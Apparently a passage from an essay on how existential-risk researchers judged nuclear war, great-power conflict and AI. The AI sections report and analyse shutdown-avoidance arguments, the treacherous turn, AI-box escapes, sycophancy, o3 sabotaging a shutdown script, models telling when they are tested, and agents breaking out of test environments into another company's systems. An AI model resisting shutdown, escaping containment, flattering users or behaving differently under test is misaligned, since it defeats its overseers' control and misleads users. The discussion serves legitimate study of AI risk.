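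- A 2013 study by Anthony Barrett and colleagues estimated the chance of an accidental war from the record of false alarms. Their median was 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%.
- Fifty national security experts, surveyed in 2015, gave a median of 4.72% over twenty years, or 0.24% a year.
- Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, thought in 2018 that there was a 1% chance of a deadly nuclear attack by any state before 2021. If one happened, they gave a 3% chance that it would kill someone in Russia. Together these come to about 0.01% a year.

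Rodriguez's estimate is the average of the three, 0.38% a year. Without the study of false alarms, it would fall by two-thirds. Researchers disagree about whether false alarms are evidence that the world has been lucky or that the checks work. Rodriguez noticed that many of them ended when officers found no other sign of an attack and stood down, and she took this as weak evidence that the checks work.

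She estimated the chance of a nuclear war between any countries at 1.1% a year. One of her inputs was the rate of 1.4% a year implied by a single wartime use of nuclear weapons in 74 years. She pointed out that this rate is a poor guide, because in 1945 only the United States had the bomb and nobody could retaliate.

Research on great-power war as a subject of its own came later. Brian Tse proposed that the effective altruism movement take it up as a cause in *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference in London. Stephen Clare then studied it with support from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. He published his estimate in *How likely is World War III?* on 15 February 2022, nine days before the invasion of Ukraine.

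Clare started from the fact that the great powers have fought one another about twice a century. If that rate still holds, the chance of such a war in any year is about 2%, and the chance of getting from 1945 to 2022 without one is 0.98^77, or 21%. Seven decades of peace would then be lucky but not very surprising, so they cannot prove that the danger has gone. Other scholars think that nuclear deterrence and trade have made peace more durable.

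He gave constant risk a starting weight of 65% and durable peace 35%, then adjusted the weights to fit the 77 peaceful years. Those years were more likely under durable peace, so the weights swapped to 35% and 65%. This gave a 45% chance of a great-power war before 2100. Durable peace still carries about a 27% chance of war over the period in this model, which accounts for nearly two-fifths of the 45%. Starting with 80% on constant risk raises the estimate to 55%, and starting with 40% lowers it to 35%.

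Clare also put the chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War at around 10%, and of one that kills everyone at about 1%. *How bad could a war get?* (Clare and Martin, 2022) explains that he reached the extinction estimate by using a power law fitted to past wars to find the chance that any given war kills eight billion people, then multiplying by the expected number of wars. Clare doubted such models, which allow a war to keep growing until nobody is left, and he found it hard to imagine how the Second World War could have killed every farmer in Australia. When a critic argued in *Can a war cause human extinction?* that past wars imply a vastly smaller risk, Clare replied that his earlier estimates were very likely too high.

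William MacAskill, another founder of effective altruism, brought the argument to a wide readership in *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022. Like Ord, he was concerned mainly with how war, or preparation for it, could speed up work on dangerous weapons and prevent cooperation on other risks. By 2023 Clare had written a full profile of the subject for 80,000 Hours, *Great power conflict*, and put the chance of direct war between great powers before 2050 at 30 to 40%.

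The estimates are easier to compare when each covers a single year:

| Source | Event | Estimate | Roughly, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours (Ord, 2020) | Full-scale nuclear war | 5% in a century | 0.05% |
| Rethink Priorities | Nuclear war between the US and Russia | 0.38% a year | 0.38% |
| Rethink Priorities | Nuclear war between any countries | 1.1% a year | 1.1% |
| Clare | Great-power war, nuclear or not | 45% by 2100 | 0.8% |
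| 80,000 Hours (Clare, 2023) | Great-power war, nuclear or not | 30–40% by 2050 | 1.3–1.9% |

The estimates differ partly because they count different events. Ord's row leaves out a war in which two countries use a few nuclear weapons each, and Clare's rows include wars in which nobody uses any. But Rodriguez's rate for the United States and Russia, if it held for a century, would give a 32% chance of war, about six times Ord's figure, and definitions can hardly explain all of that gap. Most of the rest depends on how much the false alarms change one's estimate, and on whether one trusts surveys of experts or forecasters.

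Estimates of extinction risk depend even more on the assumptions chosen. Ord put the risk at 1 in 1,000 for the century and Clare put it at 1 in 100, while one critic calculated about six in a trillion per year for nuclear war. Ord's estimate allows for undiscovered effects. Clare's extends a curve fitted to past wars far beyond the largest war on record. The critic also used past wars, but fitted curves that make giant wars much rarer. The data can't show which estimate is right, because no war has killed even a tenth of humanity.

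### Where the money went

The field's funders gave nuclear war a small share of their money. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that in 2019 donors connected with effective altruism spent about $40 million on AI risk, about the same on biosecurity, and about $11 million on all other global catastrophic risks, including nuclear war. Open Philanthropy's best-known nuclear grant, of about $3 million in 2017, paid for climate scientists to model nuclear winter. Like Sandberg's summary nine years earlier, it dealt with the effects of nuclear war rather than its prevention.

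Older foundations were spending more. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, quotes yearly totals from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database of grants:

| Year | Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
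| 2021 | $27.2 million |

Total giving on nuclear issues in 2019 was slightly larger than the movement's spending on AI. Someone who looked at these figures in 2018 could fairly have concluded that nuclear work had its own funders. By 2021 the total had fallen by two-thirds. Some of the fall may be an artefact of the data, since databases often record a multi-year grant in the year it was awarded, and late reports can make giving in recent years look lower than it was.

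The MacArthur Foundation in Chicago had supported work on international security since 1984 and, by its own estimate, provided about 45% of philanthropic funding for civil society groups on nuclear issues. In early 2021 it announced that it would stop this funding, as Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* recounts. According to the foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, a review had concluded that its nuclear programme would not achieve its goal of reducing the world's reliance on highly enriched uranium and plutonium in time. The timing had been poor, because President Donald Trump had pulled the United States out of the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018.

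The MacArthur Foundation spent over $30 million on final grants, and its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees* confirms that it would then leave the field. Grantees thought nuclear security would suffer most of the causes MacArthur was dropping because so few others paid for it, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, the arms control expert Michael Krepon complained about the timing, citing Washington's bad relations with both Beijing and Moscow and the four pairs of nuclear-armed rivals, where the Cold War had mainly one.

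The field responded with new funding. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors close to effective altruism, started making nuclear grants and opened a fund for nuclear weapons policy in 2022. Founders Pledge opened a fund for global catastrophic risks that covers war between great powers. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, listed great-power relations among its areas of interest when it opened in February 2022, but it collapsed with his company that November.

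Even with new donors, Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, expected a gap of about $5 million a year from 2024. MacArthur's last grants came to roughly $10 million a year, so new donors seem to have been on course to replace about half of that. Toma thought that even full replacement would leave the area highly neglected, and that large multi-year commitments do more than scattered small grants. Totals for recent years are slow to appear, so it is hard to say how much of the gap donors have closed by 2026.

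### What changed after February 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a great power's war on a weaker state. Great powers last fought each other in the Korean War, which ended in 1953. The invasion neither disproves Ord's statement in *The Precipice* that war between great powers seemed "almost unthinkable" this decade nor confirms Clare's 45% estimate. Clare's model counts each year without a great-power war as slight evidence for durable peace, and four more such years move its weights by about one percentage point. A calm year counts the same in the model as one in which a president threatens to use nuclear weapons.

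On 27 February 2022 President Vladimir Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a higher alert. Many people called for NATO to close Ukraine's skies to Russian aircraft. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from early 2024, Ord noted that enforcing this would have put American and Russian forces into direct combat. The journalist Bob Woodward later reported that in the autumn of 2022 American intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance that Russia would use a small nuclear weapon if its army in southern Ukraine collapsed. Ord thought in his talk that the danger had stayed below the level of the Cuban Missile Crisis and had passed its peak, but was still much worse than anyone expected when he wrote *The Precipice*. In November 2024 Russia broadened the conditions under which it says it may use nuclear weapons. It had not used any by the end of 2025.

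The same events can also be read as evidence that deterrence works. Western governments armed Ukraine but refused to send their own troops to fight, plainly because they feared nuclear war. Deterrence worked less well on Ukraine, which occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024 and damaged some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025. Clare had already cited evidence that nuclear weapons deter non-nuclear states less than nuclear ones. This is dangerous because a nuclear power can end up losing a war to a country that its nuclear weapons do not deter.

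The war has also been large by historical standards. 80,000 Hours' *What the war in Ukraine shows us about catastrophic risks* reported an American estimate of 70,000 dead soldiers in 2023, which already made the war deadlier than 80% of the wars of the past 200 years. The Second World War killed about 66 million people, including civilians.

Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise, so any government that now considers giving up a nuclear programme has reason to distrust similar ones. Cirincione's argument that countries disarm when they feel secure still holds, but it now implies that more countries will want the bomb.

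Arms control also weakened. New START allowed only one extension, and Presidents Joe Biden and Putin had used it in 2021, days before the treaty would have lapsed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for one more year if the United States did too, but a voluntary pledge would not have brought back inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and for the first time in more than fifty years no agreement limited the long-range weapons of the two largest nuclear powers.

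Two years earlier Ord had thought stockpiles would most likely grow. The record up to January 2025 is mixed. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,200 warheads worldwide, less than half of Cirincione's total for 2007, because the United States and Russia were still dismantling old ones. But about 9,600 were in military stockpiles and available for use, slightly more than in 2022. China accounted for much of the growth, going from roughly 400 warheads to at least 600 in two years. The end of New START removes a limit on American and Russian arsenals, and American planners have a reason to build more because they must now deter both Russia and China.

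India and Pakistan also attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. As in 1999, neither side used nuclear weapons. Cirincione had worried about this region more than any other. In 2008 he wrote that war between the two countries looked less likely than at any time in the past, but warned that a terrorist attack could end the calm.

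### Were the reasons for looking elsewhere good ones?

Researchers and donors who passed over nuclear war mostly said that it would probably not cause extinction, that others were already working on it, or that outsiders could do little to influence governments.

The events since 2022 do little to weaken the argument about extinction. If they doubled Ord's chance of a full-scale nuclear war to 10%, and bigger arsenals doubled the chance that such a war would be an existential catastrophe to 4%, the existential risk from nuclear war would rise from 0.1% to 0.4% in a century. Ord put the risk from AI at 10%, which is still 25 times higher. Someone who accepts his numbers and cares only about existential catastrophes would have been right to prioritize AI in 2020 and would be right today.

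This argument never applied to great-power war, however. Ord thought that eliminating such war would remove a tenth of all existential risk, including some of the risk from AI, since countries that expect to fight each other have more reason to rush AI development. The war in Ukraine offers some evidence for his view. The great powers did not fight each other there, yet the war helped end the last treaty limiting their largest weapons. A war between them would presumably do more damage to cooperation. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord said he suspected that social habit had kept people from working on the problem. He said effective altruists would recognise someone working on asteroids as an ally but might not see someone easing tension between China and America that way, although the risk from asteroids was far smaller.

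He also saw that people might use his argument to justify whatever they already wanted to do, since almost any good cause, such as better schools, could count as reducing some risk factor. This is a good reason to ask for evidence of a large effect before funding work to reduce a risk factor, but hardly a reason to ignore the largest one on his list.

The belief that the area was crowded has held up poorly. It was partly true in 2018, when foundations gave $84 million to nuclear issues and governments employed thousands of diplomats and analysts. But most government money goes to the weapons themselves, and officials are seldom free to question their own country's policy. Effective altruists prefer neglected problems, so MacArthur's exit should have led them to give more. They did give some more, but not enough to replace the lost funding, and the danger grew in the meantime. The invasion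 drew a great deal of public attention to nuclear war but did not bring in money for researchers' salaries. Ord said that experts were leaving for other careers when the world needed them more than at any time in three decades.

The doubt about whether private groups can influence nuclear policy is harder to answer. They have sometimes helped change it, and Ord credits them with helping persuade the American government to negotiate New START. Foundations also supported the research behind the programme under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after 1991. Both successes came when Washington and Moscow wanted a deal. When they did not, MacArthur's $30 million in final grants did not save New START, and nobody has shown that outside experts influenced Putin's decisions in 2022.

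Supporters of such work can still argue that researchers have to be in place before an opportunity comes. The 2021 extension took a new president less than two weeks because the treaty and the people who understood it already existed. Ord also thought private groups might now make the difference between a steep rise in warheads and a mild one. That is plausible, but only if both governments are willing to show restraint.

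80,000 Hours now lists great-power conflict among the top problems that people will face as AI advances. Among other things, it suggests becoming an expert on a relationship such as the one between the United States and China, to reduce misunderstandings and miscalculations. This kind of work could help in a case like the false alarm of 1995, or in a crisis over Taiwan that neither side wants. It would have done little to prevent the invasion of Ukraine, which Putin launched after massing an army on the border for months.

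## Advanced AI arriving as a chatbot

Existential-risk researchers paid far more attention to artificial intelligence than to great-power war, but they were wrong about the form AI would take. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free website that answers typed questions in fluent prose using a large language model, an AI system trained to predict text. Researchers had spent some twenty years preparing for a machine that pursues a goal, but the public first got an assistant that helped with homework and cover letters.

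### The machine they imagined

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In a draft, Yudkowsky (2006) noted that he had found no major earlier works to cite. He warned readers not to picture an AI as a kind of person, since two AI designs might have less in common than a human and a petunia. He wrote instead about "optimization processes", systems that hit small targets in large search spaces. A visitor being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns, but can predict where the car will stop. In the same way, a powerful AI's individual actions would be hard to predict but the outcome would not, so its builders would have to choose its goal with great care.

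He also thought the change would most likely be sudden, because an AI that could rewrite its own code might use each gain in intelligence to find the next. In one scenario, an AI that thinks a million times faster than people needs about a week, equivalent to some 19,500 years of human thought, to get from understanding proteins to building microscopic machines. The outcome would then depend on whoever built the first such system, though he added that a good plan should not fail disastrously if the jump never came.

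Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, explained why such a system might be dangerous whatever its purpose. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that harmless goals do not make an AI harmless. He presented the argument in ten minutes at a conference in March 2008. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), his example is a robot that only wants to play chess:

1. A system with inconsistent preferences wastes its resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. A system that can improve itself will remove such flaws, until it always picks the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up.
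2. A robot that someone has switched off plays no more chess, so it will try to prevent that.
3. A robot with different goals would play less chess, so it will protect the goals it has.
4. More computers and energy allow more chess, so it will acquire them without caring whom it hurts.

Suppose the robot expects to play 1,000 more games if nobody interferes, but there is a 10% chance that its owner will unplug it, so it can expect only 900. If guarding the plug takes the time of five games, it can expect 995, so it guards the plug even if it has no fear of death.

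Omohundro thought the argument held for every design, including neural networks. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined it along with four other well-known predictions in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, and judged it much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. Its weak point is the starting assumption that a system already has a lasting goal in the world and makes plans to achieve it, because software without such a goal has no reason to resist being switched off.

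Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted future AI systems into four types:

- An oracle answers questions.
- A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one.
- A sovereign pursues broad, long-range goals without further orders.
- A tool is software that has no goals, like most programs today.

Bostrom doubted that AI tools would be as safe as they sound. Software that searches widely enough for solutions might find a harmful one, or the search itself might start to behave like an agent. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI cooperates until it is strong enough to win and then strikes, so good behaviour in the laboratory would be weak evidence that it was safe. Goertzel (2015), an AI developer, reported in a review of the book that Bostrom favoured heavy regulation of advanced AI and perhaps restricting its development to a small set of government-approved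 researchers.

Much of the early discussion was about whether people could keep an advanced AI in a "box", a computer without an internet connection, and talk to it only by text. In 2002 Yudkowsky played the AI in two typed conversations, and both volunteers acting as guards agreed to let him out. The exercise looks a little like a session with ChatGPT, but the guards were wary of the danger, while ChatGPT's users were members of the public who wanted help with something.

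### How the chatbot came about

Language models descend from the early neural networks that Yudkowsky had compared to alchemy. A neural network is made of layers of simple units and trained to reduce its errors. Some early researchers believed that such a network would turn out to be intelligent, although they could not say why. Yudkowsky thought this was wishful thinking. Yet he also described a path to catastrophe in which developers build AI by accumulating working algorithms, without deeply understanding how the whole works, and this matches rather well how AI was built over the next fifteen years.

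Developers start by collecting an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and cutting it into short pieces. The network reads a passage and gives a probability to every piece that might come next. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next, so the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection. Developers don't give the network a goal in the outside world. Grammar helps it predict the next piece, but so do facts, arithmetic and a sense of what a character in a story would do next.

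The second ingredient was size. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that trains efficiently on many chips at once. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the average penalty falls as a power law of the computing power C used in training, roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, so ten times the computing power lowers it by about 11%. The gain was small but so regular that a company could predict how much better a larger model would do before paying to train it. OpenAI went from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 (2019) to 175 billion in GPT-3 (2020), which could translate or do simple sums after seeing a few examples.

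The formula predicted the penalty but not the abilities that came with it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who later worked on safety at OpenAI, says that nobody understands deep learning (the training of large neural networks) well enough to predict which abilities will appear at which size. In *On being wrong about AI*, he recalls that Yudkowsky seemed to expect someone to discover a revolutionary key to AI, and that neither of them foresaw how much AI would improve through size alone.

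A raw language model only continues a text. Given a question, it may add five more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired people to write good answers and to rank the model's answers. They trained a second network to score each answer so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores. A one-point lead means a 73% chance. They then trained the language model to produce high-scoring answers by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the raw GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

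This method came partly from the field itself. In 2017, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and colleagues at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind showed that a simulated robot could learn to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. They wanted a way to give machines goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down. Five years later, their method helped turn a text predictor into a popular chatbot.

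In 2019 OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for almost nine months because it feared misuse, and from 2020 it let approved developers use GPT-3. It then released ChatGPT to the public as a "research preview", and about a million people signed up within five days. Rival companies rushed to release their own products.

### What the early picture left out

| Feature | Early picture | What happened |
|---|---|---|
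| Purpose | A fixed goal in the world | Predicting text, then producing answers that people rate highly |
| Ability | Superhuman at nearly everything soon after reaching human level | Broad but uneven for years, and superhuman only in places |
| Contact with the world | Confined to a box | Online within months |
| Builders | One project, or a few under licence | Several rival companies, some of which let anyone copy their models |
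| Users | A handful of experts | More than a billion people |

Yudkowsky had described the human range, from a village idiot to Einstein, as a small dot on a scale that starts at an amoeba. If that were right, an AI would cross the human range almost at once. Language models instead spent years inside it, good at some things and bad at others. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could pass the American bar exam but made mistakes when it multiplied long numbers. Such a system can be very useful without being able to take over anything. It can also do harm because it is cheap. One commenter on a forum post about these surprises pointed out that AI art may be worse than a good painter's but costs almost nothing, so there will be a great deal of it.

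Whether to confine an advanced AI to a "box", cut off from the outside world, never became a practical question. ChatGPT could not search the web at first, but Microsoft connected a related model to its Bing search engine about ten weeks later. Meta gave researchers its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted it for anyone to download. That spring, hobbyists put GPT-4 into programs such as AutoGPT, which let it set its own subtasks and carry them out online. The early writers were more accurate about how few organizations would build the most powerful systems, because only a few companies can afford to train them.

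Chatbot use grew faster than almost anyone expected. In *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people worldwide. A product used this widely causes harms that no scenario about a guarded laboratory would include. Some people treat a chatbot as a friend or partner, and others have had delusions that the chatbot went along with. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide.

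Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. It is hard to know how often a chatbot causes such a crisis, because a company with a billion users will have many who were already unwell.

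The training method makes part of the complaint plausible. People tend to rate agreement highly, so a model that learns from their ratings can learn to flatter. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT fawn over users, saying it had given extra weight to their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Social media feeds have a similar fault because they promote whatever gets a reaction.

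Yudkowsky did warn that people picture AI as merely book-smart and forget that it might be superhumanly persuasive, but he meant an AI far cleverer than its audience. The lawsuits concern much weaker systems, with no plan, in long private conversations with lonely or confused people. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had seen something like this in the 1960s, when people confided in ELIZA, his very simple chatbot that imitated a therapist. The deaths and breakdowns alleged so far are far below the field's threshold for a global catastrophe. They matter to the field because developers use similar training on much stronger systems, and a system that learns to please whoever rates its answers may not do what its developers need.

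### Who came closer

Several people in or near the field foresaw parts of this, though none foresaw all of it. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who later led Open Philanthropy, complained that the Singularity Institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. In his definitions, quoted in *Tools versus agents*, an agent works out which action would best achieve an aim and then takes it, while a tool does the same calculation but reports the result to the user. His example of a tool, quoted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could and does not seek to maximise anything. Asked how to prevent human suffering, a tool might list "kill everyone" next to "cure all diseases", and a person would choose between them.

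This is how most people used ChatGPT in its first years. It offered text, which they could ignore. Karnofsky was less right about the mechanism, since a language model does not calculate the best action. The calm period when AI only gave advice was also short. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the independent writer Gwern, had explained why it would be. Gwern argued that a tool that waits for a person to approve each step is slower and less useful than one that acts, so companies will pay for agents. He also argued that an AI that chooses its own experiments will learn faster.

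Kaj Sotala, who worked at MIRI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made the best forecast of commercial release in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). They reasoned that employers adopt a machine once it does a job almost as well as a person for less money, and that a general AI would strengthen this incentive because nobody would have to redesign it for each task. Such systems might begin as "subservient tools", then take over more and more decisions until replacing them became very hard. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* also cited a suggestion by Goertzel and a co-author that governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik" made the possibility of general AI obvious to the public. ChatGPT, released in 2022, had roughly this effect.

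Sotala and Yampolskiy were surveying other people's proposals, so their article describes many possible futures, including sudden takeoffs. They also listed confinement and oracles among the more promising medium-term safeguards. Still, they showed that someone who started from companies' incentives, rather than from the nature of intelligence, could reach a fairly accurate picture with what was known in 2014.

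Christiano came closest to foreseeing the technology. In November 2016 he argued that researchers should prepare for "prosaic" AI, which could replicate human behaviour without any new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10%, and thought someone in 1990 could reasonably have given it 10 to 20%. Some MIRI researchers believed that nobody could make such a system safe. Christiano replied that this was a reason to find out early, because the methods already existed and could be studied. But he expected a superhuman version to come mainly from reinforcement learning, and his example was an automated company that maximises profit. He did not mention text prediction as the starting point.

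In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) wrote that studies of superintelligence had usually imagined a mind inside a rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed that general ability could come instead from a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task. People do now use AI as a service, for one job at a time. Drexler's division of labour fits less well, since the same general model writes poems, debugs programs and translates letters.

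The closest thing to a prediction of ChatGPT in these writings came from an outsider. In 2014, it occurred to Aaronson that one could build a vastly better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying this and assumed they had a good reason.

Nearly everyone outside the field missed it too. Dylan Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, points out that even most computer scientists did not foresee how far deep learning would go. Matthews now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he is correcting his own earlier view. As a journalist in 2015, he had dismissed the field's worries about AI. The comparison excuses the field for missing the technology, but it is a weaker excuse for missing the commercial side, since foreseeing that required no technical discovery.

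### Do well-behaved chatbots change the argument?

If the early writers were wrong about what AI would be like, they may also have been wrong about how hard it would be to make safe. Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, made this case in 2023. He had in mind arguments like the one in Yudkowsky's 2007 story about a machine that grants wishes. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far away from it, and the building explodes and throws out her body. To wish safely, he would have had to state everything he cares about, which nobody can do.

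Barnett replied that GPT-4 can judge whether an outcome is acceptable about as well as a sensible person can. It learned this from text, without anyone having to write out human values. He concluded that part of the problem was easier than the field had said, and that researchers should lower their estimate of the danger.

Yudkowsky answered that he had always expected a superintelligence to be very good at predicting what people would say, and that the difficulty was to make it care. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, added that even if the wishing machine had been a good conversationalist, somebody would still have needed to get the right content into its goals. MIRI's first technical research agenda, in 2014, had made a similar point. Bensinger conceded that neither of them had expected AI to use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it matched people at general science.

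The written record supports Yudkowsky and Bensinger's account of what they had claimed. In 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that he would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not now want anyone to die. Likewise, understanding our goals would not give a machine with the wrong goals a reason to adopt them.

But Barnett's point was that people now have a source of moral judgement that they can question and use, well before any machine is powerful enough to be a threat. He did not accuse MIRI of thinking that AI would fail to understand people. The disagreement is about how much this source of judgement helps. It helps a great deal if developers can use one model's judgement to control a stronger model, but much less if the stronger model, after enough training, finds answers that the judge wrongly approves, as the flattering version of ChatGPT did with its human raters.

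Yudkowsky had divided failures into two kinds. In a philosophical failure, the builders aim at the wrong thing, and in a technical failure, the system does not work the way they think it does. Language models have made philosophical failure less likely, because a developer can describe an aim in ordinary words and the model will usually understand it. They have done little to reduce the risk of technical failure. Developers understand the inner workings of these models less well than he had hoped anyone would before building them.

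A similar dispute concerns the treacherous turn. Some critics say that today's chatbots are general AI systems that plainly do what users want and are not biding their time, so their good behaviour is real evidence. This was a fair reading of the chatbots of 2023, which could hardly plan. The argument has been weaker since 2025, when developers began to report that some models can sometimes tell when they are being tested.

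### The reaction nobody forecast

In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, AI risk researcher Lukas Gloor argues that forecasters made a more basic mistake. They predicted what machines would be able to do but overlooked how those machines would change the world in which later ones appeared. He had made the same mistake with Covid-19, when he expected countries without lockdowns to do far worse than those with them. He did not allow for people staying at home because they had read about full hospitals.

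He says forecasters missed two reactions to AI. A system like ChatGPT was bound to alarm people who had never thought about the subject, which would make strict policies easier to propose. Companies selling increasingly useful tools would also develop a hard-to-reverse habit of releasing each one widely and connecting it to the internet. Companies wrote their own safety tests, but if the field had foreseen these reactions, it could have started earlier on tests shared by all companies, with an agreed slowdown if a system failed.

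The public reacted quickly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and over 30,000 people signed it. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November. Yudkowsky had argued in 2017 that there would be no fire alarm for general AI, meaning no event that would make it socially acceptable to worry. Gloor thinks this was wrong in at least one key respect, though he grants that experts still disagreed about how soon such AI would come.

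Gloor admits that hindsight may be misleading him. He thinks nobody could reasonably have been expected to describe today's kind of AI before GPT-2, but that a "ChatGPT moment" became foreseeable at some point between GPT-2 and GPT-3. That would have given the field two or three years to prepare.

He also wrote that, to his knowledge, no one had highlighted this path, but Sotala corrected him in the comments. The 2015 survey had argued that companies' incentives to deploy AI made boxes and oracles of limited use, and a chapter Sotala published in 2018 included a diagram showing escape from a box as only one of several ways out. Another commenter had read a good part of the book without noticing the diagram, which was in chapter 22. As with the banks in 2008, someone had already published the useful idea, but few people in the field had noticed it or built on it.

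### Back towards the agent

Since 2024 the newest systems have looked more like what early researchers pictured. Companies now give language models long courses of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They also connect the models to browsers, files and other software, and let them work for hours without supervision. This training rewards finishing the task, so Omohundro's assumption that a system works towards a goal is no longer far-fetched.

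In 2025 the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's model o3 a set of sums and a script that would shut down its computer before it finished. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the script despite an instruction to allow the shutdown, and it did so far more often without that instruction. This resembles the chess robot's behaviour, but the cause may be simpler. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the behaviour vanished in the models they tested once the instructions made clear that the shutdown mattered more than the task. The models may have misread which instruction took priority, perhaps because they had learned too strongly to finish tasks. Neither finding shows a lasting wish to survive, although a machine that blocks its own shutdown creates the same problem for its owner whatever the motive.

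In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, against their instructions, broke out of isolated test environments and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

The incident led Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI from 2011 to 2015, to ask how well the early writers had done. In August 2026 he posted assessments of four documents from before 2015, which Anthropic's Claude models had written at his request:

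| Document | Verdict, in Muehlhauser's summary |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's chapter, drafted in 2006 | Mostly right about the problem, mostly wrong about the technology |
| Omohundro's paper on drives | Some of the drives have appeared, in systems unlike those he expected |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, drafted in 2013 | Mostly right about the problem, mostly wrong about the technology |
| A 2013 conversation among Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei | Yudkowsky was both the most wrong and the most prescient |

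These verdicts are plausible, but they are weak evidence. Muehlhauser asked the models to look for errors and check their own findings, but he did not vet the results. He chose the documents and took part in one of them, as did Amodei, who now runs the company that makes Claude. The models were also trained on a lot of the field's writing about itself. An assessment prompted by a dramatic incident will tend to favour the people who warned of such incidents, and one written in spring 2023 would probably have favoured Karnofsky.

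The early picture still differs from today's AI in several ways. Today's agents learned from human writing before they learned to pursue tasks, several companies sell them, and millions of people use them at once. Nobody has yet seen one system pull far ahead of the others within days. However, Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that a takeoff might be gradual for years and then turn sudden.

Researchers' expectations have also tended to follow the latest success. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, seven of whom expected the first human-level AI to be much like the language models of the day. One of the others, Daniel Filan, recalled that many people had once expected it to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. He suspected that people were making the same mistake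 with language models. Today's agents are language models trained in the same order as AlphaGo, first on human examples and then by trial and reward, though Filan may still be right about later systems.

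## What other forecasters saw coming

If bankers, intelligence agencies and professional forecasters also missed an event, it was probably hard to foresee, and it would be unfair to single out existential-risk researchers for missing it or to infer a blind spot peculiar to their field. That excuse is much weaker if other people with the same public information did see the event coming. The comparison is complicated by luck, since thousands of people make predictions and a few will always turn out right.

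### Scoring a forecast

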